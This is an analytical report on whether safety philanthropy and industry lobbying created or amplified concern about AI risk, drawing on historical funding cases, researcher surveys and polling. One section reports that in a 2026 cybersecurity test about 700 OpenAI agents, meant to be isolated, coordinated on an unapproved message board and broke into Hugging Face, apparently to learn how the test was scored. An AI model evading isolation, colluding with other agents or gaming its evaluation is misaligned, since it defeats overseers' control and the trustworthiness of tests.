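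Republicans tried again to override state AI laws in late 2025, through the annual defense bill. Build American AI began its $10 million campaign during that attempt, which failed within weeks. Legis1 notes that 38 states enacted AI laws in the same year that Congress twice refused to override them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported in July that Republicans had tried and failed several times, and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, still wanted an override to be the foundation of any federal AI law.

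The accelerationists had more success where they needed fewer people to agree. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and his administration has since challenged some of their laws. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future endorsed the final law but kept campaigning against Alex Bores for backing the stronger version.

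Safety advocates have had no more success than the industry in getting Congress to act. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, which helped the states in 2025 and the companies in 2026. The defeat of the ban is therefore weak evidence that safety money is powerful, though it shows that a large advantage in lobbying money isn't enough to pass an unpopular law.

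The two sides may also be closer on this issue than their spending suggests. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Leading the Future says it wants a national law too, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how strict that law should be.

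## How much money has it taken to sway expert or public opinion in other fields?

In three well-documented cases, companies and foundations spent between about $70,000 and about $1 billion, in 2026 dollars, to influence what people believed about sugar, smoking and climate change. None of these efforts clearly reversed expert opinion, but the two larger ones helped confuse the public, and the tobacco companies probably also delayed regulation.

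| Case | Paid at the time | In 2026 dollars | Route | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar industry's heart disease review, 1965–1967 | $6,500 | about $70,000 | One article in a leading medical journal | Slanted the article, with no clear effect on expert opinion |
| Council for Tobacco Research, 1954–1999 | $317 million | roughly $1 billion | Research grants, and publicity about them | Muddied public debate and probably delayed policy, but didn't prevent expert agreement |
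| Foundation grants to 91 groups opposing climate action, 2003–2010 | $558 million | about $900 million | Think tanks and advocacy groups | Muddied public debate and may have delayed policy, but didn't change expert opinion |

The conversions use US consumer prices and are approximate.

### The sugar industry's $6,500

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, paid nutrition scientists at Harvard to review the research on diet and heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs the deal from the foundation's internal documents. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and saw drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967. The scientists blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar, and didn't disclose the foundation's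 funding.

A company or trade group that wants to influence doctors has good reason to target a review article, because it summarizes dozens of studies for doctors who won't read the studies themselves. When the sugar industry documents came out, many people concluded that the industry had misdirected nutrition science for decades for very little money.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer think that conclusion gets the order of events wrong. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), which reprints a Columbia University press release, the Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, but the sugar industry heard about it and then paid the same scientists to elaborate on it.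 The American Heart Association was already telling people to eat less saturated fat, and journals didn't yet require authors to disclose their funding.

Kearns and her coauthors replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the Harvard scientists had judged the studies on sugar by a double standard, regardless of what those scientists already believed. They also denied that they had concluded the review "meaningfully shaped" dietary science and policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting comments Kearns's group had made to journalists, including one that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money.

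Even if the review was unfair, it may have changed very little. The foundation seems to have got what it wanted by picking scientists who already agreed with it, which costs little and doesn't require anyone to lie. The dairy industry paid the same group and got findings that hurt it. So the sugar case is good evidence that a small payment can help get a slanted article into an important journal, but poor evidence that $6,500 changed expert opinion in the field.

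The foundation may have had more effect by withholding research than by paying for it. Kearns and her coauthors report that in the 1970s it stopped funding a project after early data strengthened the case against sugar, and that it didn't disclose the data. Ending a study saves money, so a count of spending would not include this kind of influence.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

The tobacco companies had a harder task, because the evidence was already turning against them. In December 1953 their chief executives met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed to set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. One of its early hires, Robert Hockett, had been scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation.

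Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In January 1954 the committee published a "Frank Statement" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. In it, the committee said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for independent research.

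The Council did fund scientific research. Harmon McAllister, its former vice president, testified for the defense in the US government's case against the cigarette makers. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he put the research funding at about $317 million between 1954 and 1999. Some 1,200 scientists at about 300 institutions received 1,335 grants and published at least 6,400 papers, mostly in peer-reviewed journals.

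The $317 million is roughly $1 billion in 2026 dollars, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 alone. The Council's payments grew over time, reaching about $20 million in 1997 against an average of $7 million a year, and later dollars need less adjustment for inflation. If it had paid the same amount every year, the adjusted total would be closer to $2 billion.

The total leaves out both the Council's "Special Projects", which industry lawyers helped choose, and the companies' direct gifts. *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports, for example, that Rockefeller University acknowledged receiving $7.2 million in unrestricted money from one company between 1975 and 1988.

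Most of the Council's research was real, but it was largely about subjects other than smoking. In 1959 its scientific director listed the research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, observed in 1963 that most of the work wasn't designed to test whether cigarettes caused disease. The companies then publicized how much they were spending, and argued that even after all this research nobody had proved the link. Scientists with good reputations were more useful for this purpose because they made the search look sincere.

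This did little to stop experts from agreeing that smoking causes cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the evidence from a 1939 paper by two surgeons, through a 1950 study in a leading medical journal, to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By then the tobacco industry's committee had been working for ten years. In a 1958 document, the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers complained that the committee had thoroughly discredited itself by repeating "not proven".

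Tobacco companies could not rely on the scientists they funded. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute* describes a Harvard program that received $7 million over eight years. Its lead researcher, Gary Huber, got the job after expressing a view the industry liked, but by 1978 he had reached conclusions that worried the companies.

The campaign did better with the public and with governments. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of more recent tobacco company tactics, blames industry disinformation for significant delays in dealing with the harm from smoking. That is probably right, but nobody can say how many years of delay came from the Council's grants, because the companies also advertised, lobbied and fought lawsuits, and their customers were addicted to nicotine. A legal settlement dissolved the Council in 1998. In August 2006 a federal judge found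 that the cigarette makers had broken the racketeering law but imposed only minor sanctions, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

### Brulle's 91 organizations

Much of the traceable money in the climate case came from foundations, which makes it a closer comparison to philanthropy. In a 2014 study, the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 118 US organizations that opposed action on climate change and found usable funding data for 91 of them. Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers* reports that 140 foundations made 5,299 grants to these groups between 2003 and 2010, worth $558 million. Together, the groups took in just over $900 million a year from all sources, or about $1.5 billion in 2026 dollars.

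The $900 million is the groups' total yearly income, though people often quote it as the yearly budget for opposing climate action. As *Nonprofit Quarterly* points out, many of the groups work on several issues, so only part of their income went to climate. A large conservative think tank, for example, also writes about taxes, health care and defense. If a tenth of the income went to climate work, which is a guess, the groups spent about $150 million a year on it in 2026 dollars. The $558 million can't all be counted as climate spending either, since foundations often give money for a group's general work.

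Some of the donors are also unknown. Brulle found that traceable funding fell while more money came through Donors Trust and Donors Capital, which pass on gifts without naming the givers. Donors Trust came to supply about a quarter of the traceable foundation money, and the original donors of that share are anonymous.

Climate scientists didn't change their minds. In 2007, in the middle of the period Brulle studied, the United Nations' climate panel called global warming "unequivocal". The groups may have had more success in Congress, where a bill to limit emissions passed the House in 2009 but never got a vote in the Senate. However, senators from coal states had their own reasons to oppose the bill, and the country was coming out of a deep recession. Brulle measured how much money the groups received but didn't test whether the bill would have passed without them.

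### How much does a sponsor change a study?

Medical research offers better measurements, because thousands of trials address similar questions with different sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. At that second rate, if 60 of every 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

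By the usual measures, the sponsored studies were at least as careful as the others, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to test products they expect to work. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

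Review articles seem more vulnerable. Another Cochrane review found that systematic reviews by authors with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely as other systematic reviews to favor the treatment in their conclusions, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Only two studies compared the reviews' results, and they found no difference. So a funder may influence how authors describe the evidence without changing the numbers, and a busy doctor may read only the description.

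The gap can be much wider when a whole industry is at stake. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Among studies without financial conflicts, 95.1 percent found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those funded by the tobacco industry. The two groups of researchers may have asked different questions, which would explain some of the difference. That can still mislead readers, because a company can fund research on the questions least likely to embarrass it.

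A sponsor can slant many studies without changing a field much. If it pays for a tenth of all studies, and 80 percent of those are favorable instead of the usual 60 percent, the share of favorable studies in the whole field rises only from 60 to 62 percent. The sponsor would have more influence by paying for the one review that everyone reads, provided nobody else writes a rival.

### Persuading voters

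Political campaigns have spent far more than any of these groups on changing minds, and experiments suggest they often fail. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random group of voters by mail, phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters the campaign did not contact. Their best estimate was that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

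Kalla and Broockman think such results occur because most voters follow their party and have already heard whatever else they care to know. The usual explanation, that each side's advertising cancels out the other's, can't apply here because an opponent doesn't know which voters are in the experiment and can't aim a reply at them. Contact long before an election did persuade some people, but the effect faded before they voted. The finding is consistent with the crypto industry's experience in Senate races. It spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in both 2024 and 2026, and he lost the first race and won the second. But the experiments provide less evidence on television and online ads than on personal contact.

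Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. Targeting helped too. Working America, the canvassing group behind the nine new experiments, tested its message early to see who was open to it. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polling and intuition.

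These experiments measured votes for candidates, which are only loosely related to beliefs about an issue. Someone firmly loyal to a party may not yet have an opinion about an unfamiliar technology, so early messages about it could have more effect, at least until the parties take sides.

### Total spending and bottlenecks

The average paper from the Council for Tobacco Research cost about $160,000 in 2026 dollars, more than twice as much as the sugar industry's review. Most of those papers had no special influence on what doctors thought about smoking. The sugar review was valuable to its sponsor because it was at a bottleneck, a point where a few people decide what many others will read or do. Other bottlenecks include a committee that writes medical guidelines, the staff who draft a bill, and a primary with low turnout.

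A funder can therefore have a lot of influence despite being outspent 100 to 1 overall, if the other side spends little at the points that matter. But a critic who makes this argument has to identify those points and give some reason to think the outcome would have been different without the money. In the sugar case, such a point is easy to identify, but years of archival research haven't settled whether the money changed the outcome.

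The cases also suggest that creating doubt is cheaper than creating agreement. The tobacco companies needed only a few respectable skeptics and an open question, and they benefited from every year that governments did nothing. To create agreement, a funder has to win over people who have other sources of money and rival theories, and who can build their reputations by proving colleagues wrong. Even with a billion dollars, the tobacco companies couldn't persuade experts that cigarettes were harmless, and smokers' families could see evidence of the harm.

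Swaying opinion can take less money in two cases. A small payment can reinforce a view that most experts already hold, as the sugar industry's payment may have done. Agreement could also cost less in a new field, where one donor might pay most of the specialists before anyone else takes an interest. In both cases, the date the funding began is important evidence, because money can't have created an opinion that was already widespread by then.

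### Companies with a product and donors without one

Sugar and tobacco companies were protecting sales and knew which conclusions they needed. Every year of delay brought in revenue that could pay for more research and publicity. A donor who sells nothing has no such income to defend and usually has no evidence to hide. Cochrane's figures for drug companies are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much a foundation's grants would slant research.

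Foundations can still be biased, because donors may care more about an idea than a company cares about any one product. Johns and Oppenheimer note that experts' preconceptions and past public positions can shape their analysis even when no company is involved. A foundation that chooses researchers who share its worries is doing much the same thing the sugar industry did when it chose the Harvard group, even if the foundation is sincere and discloses every grant.

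All three efforts aimed to make people less worried and to keep governments from acting. Many AI safety donors want new rules, so they have the harder job of convincing people that something is wrong and then getting them to act on it. The tobacco companies' $1 billion is therefore a poor guide to what these donors would need to spend.

These three famous cases are also a skewed sample. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of documents, and Kearns and her colleagues found the sugar papers in archives. Sponsored reviews that had no effect get little attention, and donors who succeeded quietly may have left no records. The three cases can show that money sometimes distorts a debate, but not how often it does or how much money it usually takes.

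## Did beliefs about AI risk follow the money?

Money amplified the concern about AI and strongly influenced which dangers and remedies get attention, but it probably didn't create the concern. AI researchers gave about the same odds of catastrophe in 2023 as in 2016, although safety funding had grown many times over. Some of the most prominent people who warn about AI never needed donors' money. The public became more worried soon after ChatGPT came out, when donors funded very little that ordinary people would see.

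### The critics' case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruists. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

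Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI. In the Techdirt article *2023*, she told readers to "follow the money" and counted half a billion dollars from effective altruism since 2014. By late 2025 her total was more than $1 billion. That is plausible, since adding Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 to her earlier figure gives $1.02 billion. She described the resulting movement as "a top down one" rather than grassroots. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the spread of these groups to just three donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

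Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, had already questioned the motives of people who warn about it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compares them to the Baptists and bootleggers of the Prohibition era in the United States. The Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was destroying society, and the bootleggers profited from the ban because it shut down legal sellers. In AI, he argues, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out startups. He thinks many safety researchers are bootleggers too: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

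Critics on the left distrust the same donors for a different reason. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, says in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that effective altruists were once easy to avoid but are now "at the forefront of all of the funding", and gives Anthropic as an example. She thinks their money speeds up AI rather than slowing it, and that companies talk about safety to avoid responsibility for harm they already cause.

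Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expanded on this in a paper that Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into a group of related ideologies, including effective altruism. The donors they list include Andreessen and Elon Musk as well as Moskovitz and Tallinn, so the total isn't a measure of AI safety funding.

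The argument can work even if nobody is lying. Suppose a senator's aide reads a survey of AI researchers, an open letter, a think tank report and a news story, all of which mention a risk of catastrophe. All four might come from grantees of one donor, Open Philanthropy, even though they look independent. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys, the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, and the think tank CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that it has also funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian.

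Donors manufactured the consensus only if they funded much of the work that warns of catastrophe, that work changed people's minds, and those people wouldn't have changed their minds without it. The first claim is largely right, at least for organizations that work full time on the problem, but the other two are much harder to defend.

### The believers came before the big donors

Some of the best evidence against the theory comes from Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. It collects old forum posts in which effective altruists discussed using global poverty to attract recruits and telling them about AI later. In 2011 one of them told a high-school student that a careers group was right to talk publicly about saving lives and to "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning risks to humanity's survival. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential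 writer on AI risk, called work on such risks "the actual plot".

The posts suggest that the movement changed some people's minds. Its 2017 survey found that new members usually cared most about poverty at first and took up other causes later. Donors funded some of the organizations that recruited these members, so the critics are partly right.

But the posts show that the movement had committed believers years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. The field had very little money in those early years. Tallinn took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and then began donating to it.

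A critic could reply that a few hundred people on internet forums aren't a consensus, and that the donors' real achievement was to spread the idea to everyone else. Testing this objection requires looking at researchers outside the movement.

### What AI researchers say

In several surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run outcomes. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

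| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Safety funding that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | $6.6 million, whole field |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | no comparable figure |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 5% | $46 million, Open Philanthropy alone |

The median didn't change while funding rose at least sevenfold. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38 percent figure as evidence of broad concern. The fall may not be real, because the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Still, a fall would be surprising if donors were buying researchers' opinions.

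Concern among researchers goes back further. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance that machines smarter than people would turn out badly or extremely badly at about one in three. Some of the groups surveyed had a special interest in such machines. But even the most-cited AI researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome an 8 percent chance on average, though only 29 of them answered.

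These numbers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. The average was higher because a minority gave very high odds. A third version asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because people couldn't control AI. Its median was 10 percent, higher than for the broader question, even though a disaster can't be more likely from one cause than from any cause. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

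Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes his criticism and reports that about 20,000 researchers received invitations. If other skeptics also refused, the results exaggerate researchers' concern.

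AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it uses several wordings, keeps the questions almost identical from year to year, and has compared the demographics of people who did and didn't respond. The demographic check doesn't help much here, since two professors of the same age in the same country can have opposite views on extinction. But there is a limit to how much refusals could distort the result. Half of respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, so even if every researcher who didn't respond thought it was zero, about 7 percent of everyone invited would have put it that high. The lack of change between surveys is also more reliable than the level of concern, since skeptics could refuse in any year.

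Because AI Impacts has taken money from safety donors, surveys by other groups are valuable. A British team asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI and read thousands of answers. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which didn't make the top ten, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* from Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research program.

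The two results are compatible, because someone can think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But the British survey counts against the claim that AI researchers as a group regard extinction as their main concern, and against the idea that a decade of grants converted the field to that view.

People close to the safety movement are much more worried than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a gathering with ties to effective altruism gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before the event started. Donors seem to be gathering worried people more than changing the views of researchers in general.

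The 2023 survey came before the large increase in funding in 2025 and 2026, so it can't show whether the recent money changed researchers' minds. If a new survey with the same questions found a big rise in concern, critics would have a stronger case, though the great changes in AI since 2023 could also explain the rise.

### People who didn't need the money

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had thought AI as capable as people was decades away, until progress changed his mind. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026). He was in his seventies and already famous, so a safety grant would have been of little use to him.

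Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited living scientist, said the same year that AI had a 20 percent chance of turning out catastrophically. He is a less clear example than Hinton, because in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million over four years to fund safety research by him and two colleagues. In 2025 he started a nonprofit with money from several safety donors. But his laboratory had much larger grants from the Canadian government, and he could easily have raised money for research unrelated to catastrophe.

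Many of the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had a financial reason not to, because they own shares in their employers and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By August there were over 1,200 signers, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Pirate Wires is hostile to effective altruism, but it still considers the signers sincere and wrote that they "are scared of what they've built."

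The employees who signed the letter aren't a random sample. For a decade, donors paid for the training and research that created what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities and government. Some signers probably took a donor-funded course or worked at a donor-funded nonprofit before they joined OpenAI or Anthropic. Checking the signers' careers would help show how much this matters. If most had such a background, the letter would be much weaker evidence of independent concern. Even then, working at a frontier company would have given them plenty of chances to change their minds.

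Andreessen thinks alarmed insiders exaggerate the danger to make their work look important, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Vanity is a plausible motive for some of them, but safety donors didn't create it, so it doesn't support the theory that donors bought a consensus.

### What the public fears

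Changes in public concern about AI don't match the growth in safety funding. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and was 50 percent in 2025, although Coefficient's giving grew several-fold between those two dates.

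Safety groups may have contributed to the jump. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the extinction statement followed in May. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both documents cost very little to produce, and they got enormous press coverage partly because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT.

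Sacks's comparison with China doesn't work either. His figures match an Ipsos survey published in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of Dutch respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Both groups were about as skeptical as Americans, though neither country is a main target of safety donors. Respondents in Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as optimistic as those in China. Differences in wealth, trust in institutions and experience of economic growth probably explain this pattern better than American philanthropy.

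For most of the past decade, donors weren't trying to persuade the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a report that described most safety advocacy as "insider-focused" and "disconnected from broader public energy". Campaigners have started to change this. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. Such videos could change opinions later, but they came too late to explain the jump in 2023.

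In a newsletter post listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, Weiss-Blatt also reported on a study in which doomsday warnings neither worried nor mobilized the public. She presents this as a reason safety groups are changing their message. If she is right, it is hard to see how years of the old message could have created the public's distrust.

Many voters have more immediate complaints. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage reports. The question combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which were about issues such as electricity, water and land. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes an organizer who thinks worries about the present could lead people to take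 extinction seriously too: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", so the concern did not come only from METR, whose account a suspicious reader might discount because it depends on donations.

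An event like this could change people's minds without any donor's help. Hashim and Irwin partly blame "rogue AI incidents" and the backlash to them for Leading the Future's troubles. They think voters now want regulation so strongly that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that".

The reaction to three resignations also suggests that public attention to AI researchers' warnings grew in 2026. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post criticizing its approach to safety got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in two days. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, posted a resignation much like Leike's and got more than 100 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people discovered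 that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

Donors can't have bought most of that attention. Most of the extra money they committed in the summer went to research groups, and little of it could have reached the public by September. The break-in and the growing power of the models are better explanations. But a post can also go viral by luck, and no published poll measured opinion just before and just after the break-in.

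### Where the money did make a difference

Safety money clearly amplified the warnings, especially among people in government. Transformer credits the insider approach with results including President Biden's 2023 order on AI and Britain's hiring of top technical experts for its AI Security Institute. Fast Company Middle East argues that ChatGPT's arrival gave effective altruists a great opportunity to convince the world of the danger. They could take it because donors had already paid for organizations with staff, policy proposals and experts ready to talk to reporters. Without those organizations, officials would probably still have started to worry about AI, but later and with fewer specific ideas about what to do.

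Safety money had its strongest effect on which dangers people study. A graduate student who worries about an AI takeover can apply for fellowships, grants and jobs that hardly existed ten years ago. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, points out in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment research, and argues that such spending makes superintelligence seem inevitable and controlling it seem like the most urgent question. Money on this scale can change what a field studies even if no researcher changes their mind.

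Gebru says effective altruists are "preventing me from doing my job". She and her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models criticized the 2023 pause letter for "fearmongering and AI hype", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The British survey supports part of their complaint, since existential risk is far more prominent in media and policy debates than among researchers' own worries.

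Donors are only partly responsible for this. Extinction makes a better headline than a biased hiring program, regardless of who funds the reporting. Many safety grants also pay for work on current problems, such as AI models that deceive their users or help hackers. Gebru's concerns could get more attention if other foundations funded work on them, without safety donors giving any less.

Donors also influence which remedies people consider. They have funded much more work on testing models and making them controllable than on worker protections or breaking up large companies. A donor who thinks the main danger is loss of control would naturally make these choices. But someone who sees experts discussing only a few solutions may not realize that funding helped determine which ones.

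### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Company leaders may benefit from warnings about their own products. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity imply that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. They also suggest that only a few responsible companies should build AI, and they shift attention from the harm the products do now to harm they might do later. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* says a European leader praised voluntary rules just after repeating the 2023 warning, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch compares the chief executives to tobacco companies, but thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked than secretly coordinated it.

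In a related criticism of the donors, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) describes philanthropy linked to the big AI companies as "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale", and argues that effective altruism encourages very rich people to see themselves as great altruists. Anthropic's founders may well improve their reputations by pledging. But this is a criticism of why people give, and it would apply equally if they gave to hospitals.

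The evidence that executives invented the danger for profit is weak. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. He had no AI company to advertise then, although fear of AI later helped OpenAI recruit people and raise money. Warnings can also backfire. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when companies tell Americans how powerful AI could become, the obvious response is "Then why are you racing to build it?"

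Executives could sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still use that danger to get rules that suit them. But the companies' motives don't support Sacks's argument, because if extinction talk is mainly a sales strategy, the AI industry is paying for much of the alarm and safety philanthropists are responsible for less of it.

### The same test for optimism

If funding is a reason to distrust people who warn about AI, it's a stronger reason to distrust many of those who say it will be wonderful. As Disconnect points out, Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI companies, and those shares would be worth more if people believed his essay. He is also one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future. Sacks cofounded a venture capital firm. These investors could gain far more from light regulation than a safety researcher earns in salary.

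The evidence doesn't show that money created the optimism about AI either. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 25 percent chance of a good outcome and 20 percent of an extremely good one, against 10 percent for bad and 5 percent for extremely bad. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Most of these people weren't venture capitalists, and many had good reasons to expect better medicine and faster science. People can also favor light regulation without being paid to, for instance because they fear that China will get ahead or that rules will protect the biggest companies.

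The table applies the same three questions to both sides.

| What did money do? | Alarm about AI | Optimism and calls for light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Create the belief | Very unlikely among researchers, unlikely among the public | Unlikely |
| Amplify it | Yes, mainly among officials and journalists | Yes, but with little success among voters |
| Shape which risks and remedies dominate | Yes, toward loss of control and technical safety research | Yes, toward competition with China and overriding state laws |

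The accelerationists spent more on lobbying and had better access to the White House, but they couldn't make the public like AI. This is further evidence that money from donors on either side has limited power to create beliefs about AI.

Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. His answer in 2023 was that AI "doesn't have goals" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together to get information they weren't supposed to have. This doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but it is good evidence that the comparison with a toaster was wrong, regardless of who pays the people pointing it out.
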